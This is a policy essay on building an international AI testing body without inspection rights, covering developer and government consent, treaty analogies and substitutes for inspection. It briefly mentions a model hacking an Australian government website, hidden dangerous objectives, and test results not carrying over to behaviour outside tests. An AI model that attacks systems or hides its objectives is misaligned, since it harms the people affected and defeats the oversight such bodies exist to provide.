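States could create a testing body staffed by experts from many countries but without the power to demand a model. No such body exists, though several groups called for something close to it in the autumn of 2026. Twenty-two political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, asked UN members on 21 September to explore an institution that could set standards for AI and "enable verification", according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders also want mandatory tests before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

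In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set rules for containing models that are good at hacking (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). In late November, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for more international cooperation in testing new models (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*, 2026).

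"Verification" could mean anything from reading a developer's safety report to running its model in its own data centre, and governments would still have to negotiate which. They would probably find it easiest to agree on the weakest version, a body that can only ask for models.

Such a body would find it harder than AISI or CAISI to win developers' cooperation. A developer that works with a national institute may get government contracts, secret intelligence about attackers and perhaps milder laws in return. An international body has no public services to run and no parliament to pass laws, so it could not offer the contracts or the milder laws. It could not easily exchange classified information with a company either, because its staff would come from many countries. The US government would probably object to Chinese experts handling unreleased American models if China joined, but without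 China the body would find it hard to get access to China's closed models.

### Two consents for every model

The body would need consent from both the developer and the developer's home state to test each unreleased model, as AISI does with American models.

Suppose a developer agrees to share a new model 90% of the time, and its home state allows this 80% of the time. If the two decisions are independent, the body can test the model 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). For five models from five developers, the chance of testing all five is 0.72⁵, or about 19%, if all ten decisions are independent.

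In practice, developers' decisions are not independent, because one government can stop several developers at once. The White House request of September 2026 went to both OpenAI and Anthropic. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the reversal of that request restored AISI's access to Google DeepMind's models too. If so, one White House decision affected three developers.

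The table compares five separate home-state decisions with a single decision that covers all five models. The developers still decide separately in both cases.

| | Five separate home-state decisions | One home-state decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of models tested | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Chance that the body tests all five | 19% | 47% |
| Chance that it tests none | 0.2% | 20% |

The body is more likely to see every model if only one government has to agree, but the chance that it sees none rises from about 1 in 580 to 1 in 5. That is a worse arrangement for a body whose main job is to warn governments, because if one model is missing, the other four still show roughly how fast abilities are growing. A total loss of access would probably come during a political dispute or after an alarming advance, when member states most wanted information.

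If the five developers were split between two countries whose governments decided separately, the chance that the body would see nothing would fall to about 4%. In practice the second country would have to be China, so the body would need to stay on good terms with two rival governments.

### What the network of AI institutes has tested

The closest thing to an international testing body so far is a network of government institutes that launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's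 *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The network published three joint tests in its first year:

| Published | Led by | Subject | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The US, the UK and Singapore | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Two open-weight models |
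| July 2025 | The UK, Singapore and Japan | Whether AI agents leak secrets, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks | Open-weight and closed models |

Meta had already published the weights of Llama 3.1, so the testers did not need cooperation from Meta or the American government. The same is true of the other open-weight models. Testers need only an ordinary customer account to test a closed model that is already on sale. None of the three exercises shows that a developer or a home state would let the network test an unreleased model.

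In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean staff aimed to learn how to run a test jointly, not to discover dangers. They met weekly in October and November 2024 and ran three public sets of questions on the model. In their report, published by NIST, they acknowledge that these tests were probably "saturated", meaning that strong models score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

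Public questions are also weaker tests because developers can train models on them. The American centre has been moving towards private ones. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale keeps private so that models cannot learn them in advance. An international body would need private tests too, and each extra country that holds a copy makes a leak more likely.

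The United States helped lead the first exercise, but *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, does not list it among the participants in the second. It does not appear among the participants in the third either. Rost writes that the country withdrew from joint testing and that the network's coordinating role is increasingly nominal. That may be too harsh, since AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists the United States as a member in July 2026, when the network completed its first guidance on good testing practice. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This gave the office practice a year before it received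 legal powers to evaluate models.

### What nuclear, chemical and biological treaties show about access

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, had a legal right to inspect Iraq before 1991 but missed the country's nuclear weapons programme. Its inspectors could normally visit only the places where Iraq had declared nuclear material. They went regularly to the Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared material there, while Iraq secretly worked on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The IAEA discovered the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council made Iraq open any site to inspectors.

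This failure led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it has to declare much more of its nuclear work and let inspectors into undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice. But accepting it is voluntary, so the countries that cause the most concern can decline, as Rost points out. A legal right does not guarantee entry either. In 1993 the IAEA used an older power to request a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused.

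An international body that tests only the AI models developers offer would resemble nuclear inspectors who visit only declared buildings, but the testing itself would be different. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium without being able to build a bomb. Rost argues that AI has no equivalent, because a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Testers may also need to be good at the skill they are testing for.

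The political bargain is different too. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in return for civilian nuclear technology, while the five recognised nuclear powers were largely exempt. An AI body would have to examine companies in the most powerful countries, which already have the technology.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a stronger inspection right on paper. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused country cannot lawfully refuse. The treaty organisation's executive council can stop an abusive request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Yet no state is known to have requested one. A request is close to a public accusation, it might expose the accuser's intelligence sources, and the inspectors might find nothing. If an AI treaty ever includes an inspection right,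 it would be sensible to let the body's staff use it without waiting for one government to accuse another.

Timing would be a bigger problem for AI than for chemical weapons. The accused country can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive at its border. Many chemicals leave traces for much longer than that, but a model is a set of files. A 10-gigabit connection can copy a terabyte of weights in less than 15 minutes, so a developer could move a model abroad and delete the original long before inspectors entered the site. Violations would also be harder to identify, because no treaty defines an illegal model, while inspectors who found nerve gas in a warehouse would know they had found a violation.

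The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then built a huge secret weapons programme. Britain and America learned much about it from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected in 1989. Member states later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk. Opponents of an AI inspectorate could make both arguments.

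Biology is in some ways the closest comparison, because one laboratory can make either a vaccine or a weapon, just as one AI model can repair software or attack it. But a biological weapons laboratory can be small and has no customers, whereas frontier AI developers need enormous data centres and release most of their best-known models. An AI body without inspectors would therefore have more to examine than is available under the biological weapons treaty.

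### Substitutes for inspection

**National institutes could share their test results with the body.** It would then learn what AISI, for example, had found in an unreleased model, without a second group of testers having to handle the model. Britain is already offering AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But findings can contain a company's secrets or a list of weaknesses, so the institute, the developer and the home state may all have to agree before a report goes abroad. If AISI got access to 72% of models and could share its findings on 90% of those, the body would receive findings on about 65% of all models. When AISI loses access, every country that relies on its reports loses that information too.

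**Contracts with developers.** A contract can be firmer than a memorandum of understanding. It could name the model versions to be tested, set a minimum number of days for testing and guarantee the right to publish, and a court or arbitrator could award damages if the developer broke it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, states that a credible agreement needs to give evaluators full editorial control, require them to be open about their access, and rule out any payment that depends on what they find.

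An international body paid by its member states could meet the conditions on money more easily than a private evaluator can. Improving its bargaining position would be harder, because a company could still refuse to sign or renew a contract. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between companies and their outside evaluators. Under a contract, the body would also see only what the company agreed to show. If the company's home state then forbade access, the company would probably not have to pay damages, because contracts commonly excuse a party when its government makes it illegal to keep its promise.

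**Access as a condition of market entry.** A group of countries could agree to bar developers from selling a frontier model in their markets until the body has tested it. Testing would show what the model can do as sold and, if the rules required it, with its safeguards off. The EU already has powers over models on its market, and a larger group of countries would give developers more reason to comply.

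Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American version of this idea about a month after the June 2026 order against Anthropic. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a standards body that the US government would back and developers would pay for. At first, developers would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal.

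A developer can avoid a condition on market access by staying out of the market. That threat is serious for a small country but much weaker against the United States. Hassabis wants his standards to cover foreign models, but did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. Open-weight models are especially hard to control through market access because people can download them in a country where the developer has never sold anything. The developer's home state can also prevent compliance by forbidding the developer to share the model or by threatening trade penalties against countries that demand it.

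An international body without inspection rights could still test open-weight models, because nobody can realistically stop it once a developer has published the weights. It could remove the safeguards, examine the model's internal calculations and take as long as it likes. If open-weight models stay only a few months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, these tests would also show roughly what the closed models could do some months earlier.

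The main cost of testing open-weight models is hardware. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can't hold that much, although testers can compress the weights. The body can also test closed models that are sold to the public, but only with their safeguards on and under terms that may let the developer close its account. Both kinds of testing produce results only after a model's release, so they are poorly suited to early warning, though they would give the body good practice.

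A register of incidents could reveal accidents that a test before release would miss, including accidents with models that only a developer's staff use. The 400 scientists want such a register to become public eventually. Both victims and developers can report incidents. Australia, for example, did not need OpenAI's consent to discuss the model that hacked one of its government websites.

A developer can still fail to notice an incident or decide that it does not meet the definition. The home state can make the details secret. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because a careful company that finds many small problems may look worse than a careless one that finds none. Most importantly, a report comes after something has gone wrong.

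An international body could offer AI companies' employees a secure way to contact it. An employee can reveal what no outside test would, for example that a company gave testers a weaker version of a model or kept a dangerous model to itself. But the body could not protect anyone from dismissal or prosecution, which takes domestic law. California's SB 53, for example, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Employers can discourage staff from reporting with confidentiality agreements, and governments can threaten them with secrecy laws if the work is classified.

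A tip is much more useful to a body that can investigate it. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors visited it the following year. An AI body without inspection rights that received a similar tip could ask the developer for an explanation, pass the information to a government or publish it, but it might have no way to find out whether the tip was true.

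**Checks on computing hardware** could reveal where somebody is training a large model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, fewer than make any of the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with. Governments could therefore register the chips and track them from owner to owner. He also describes a proposal to send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, though the auditor would learn nothing about the work itself.

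An auditor could detect a large secret run with fairly few checks. If a developer secretly used 5% of its registered chips, an auditor who checked 60 registered chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those used secretly (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But these checks would miss any unregistered chips, just as inspections missed Iraq's undeclared buildings.

Even perfect hardware checks would show only that a training run took place, not whether the model could help someone build a weapon. They also need the cooperation of the country where the data centre is. Belfield accepts that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if training needed much less computing power, or if developers could spread it over many sites.

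Belfield suggests allowing a country to import the most advanced chips only if an International AI Agency has certified its rules. This would give the agency something to offer in return for cooperation, as the IAEA's founders could offer civilian nuclear technology. It might work well on countries that import chips, but it would do little to persuade the United States, whose export controls help decide who gets the chips, and China is developing its own.

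### Britain's plan for the G20 and American opposition

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, from the United States in December 2026. NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he wanted to use the presidency to agree "a single set of global principles and standards" on AI. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that he hoped to conclude a "Manchester Compact". The leaders' summit will be held in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

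Burnham proposes four guardrails. Humans should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the public should benefit from the technology. The proposal for independent checks matters most for testing, but the government's summary does not name the experts or explain what happens if a developer refuses them access. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami later in December.

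According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. This makes some sense, because a British law could not make an American developer break an American order. But it also puts Britain in a weak negotiating position, because it would be asking other countries to accept independent checks that British law does not yet require.

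Some people in the British government expect the work to have two stages, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico analysis. The first would produce technical standards, and AI companies could largely police their own compliance. The second would be a formal global agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, but officials don't expect detailed talks to begin until next year.

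Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. According to the Czech magazine Respekt's *Británie má v plánu navrhnout globální pravidla pro regulaci AI*, he told the UN that governments had agreed on principles, that each had applied them in its own way, and that this had worked. But most of those governments already had regulators with a legal right to examine banks, so the principles could guide how they used existing powers. Britain and the United States have no similar power over unreleased AI models.

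In a UN speech the same day, President Trump rejected any attempt to regulate AI globally, Respekt reports. He had written on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. American opposition would damage any testing body because most leading developers are American.

The United States may object less to foreign testing than to a permanent international organisation. In October it dropped its objection to AISI's access after a close ally lobbied it privately. A body with 20 or more members would probably not get the same treatment, especially if China were a member. For the next few years, the most realistic arrangement may be for AISI to test American models and share what it can with other countries, despite the weaknesses of that substitute.

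### Would a weak body do more harm than good?

A body without inspection rights could offer false assurance, even if its findings were accurate. Developers might advertise that international experts had tested their models, and governments might treat this as a reason not to pass a law. In Iraq, IAEA inspectors correctly found that the declared nuclear material was in place, but other countries learned almost nothing from this about the secret programme.

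Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot repeat the check under similar conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A claim that a model has no dangerous hidden objective could be fragile in both ways if it were based on one short test of a model that no other tester can access. A finding that an open-weight model can break into a certain network would be less fragile, because others can download the model and repeat the test. This suggests that the body could report the dangers it found and the abilities it measured, but should never certify a model as safe.

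Governments may not learn much about how models behave outside tests, even from accurate results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. AISI is similarly cautious about the protections that developers would have to demonstrate. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which AISI told the Prime Minister that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

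The best argument for starting without inspection rights is that a body can gain powers later. Belfield imagines his agency growing in stages from the existing network, beginning with shared evaluations and ending with trial inspections of data centres. The IAEA was useful in 1991 partly because it already had trained inspectors when the Security Council opened Iraq to inspection, and six years later it had a stronger protocol. If an AI disaster made governments willing to allow inspections, a body that had spent years testing open-weight models would be ready much sooner than a new one.

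International arrangements don't always gain stronger powers over time, though. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no inspectors. The IAEA had two advantages that a purely voluntary AI body would lack. Countries already had a legal duty to admit its inspectors, which the Additional Protocol could extend, and the inspectors' failure in Iraq became impossible to deny. If an AI body misses a dangerous model because nobody submitted it for testing, the public may never find out.

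On balance, a body without inspection rights seems worth creating if it is open about what it has not seen. Its founding agreement could require a public entry for every major frontier release, stating whether the body had asked for the model, which version it received, how long it had to test it, and whether the developer or the home state had refused. A developer might decline to explain a refusal, but it could not stop the body from recording that it had asked and received nothing. If such a register had existed on 1 September 2026, the public could have learned on the day Mythos 5.1 was released that it had not been tested.
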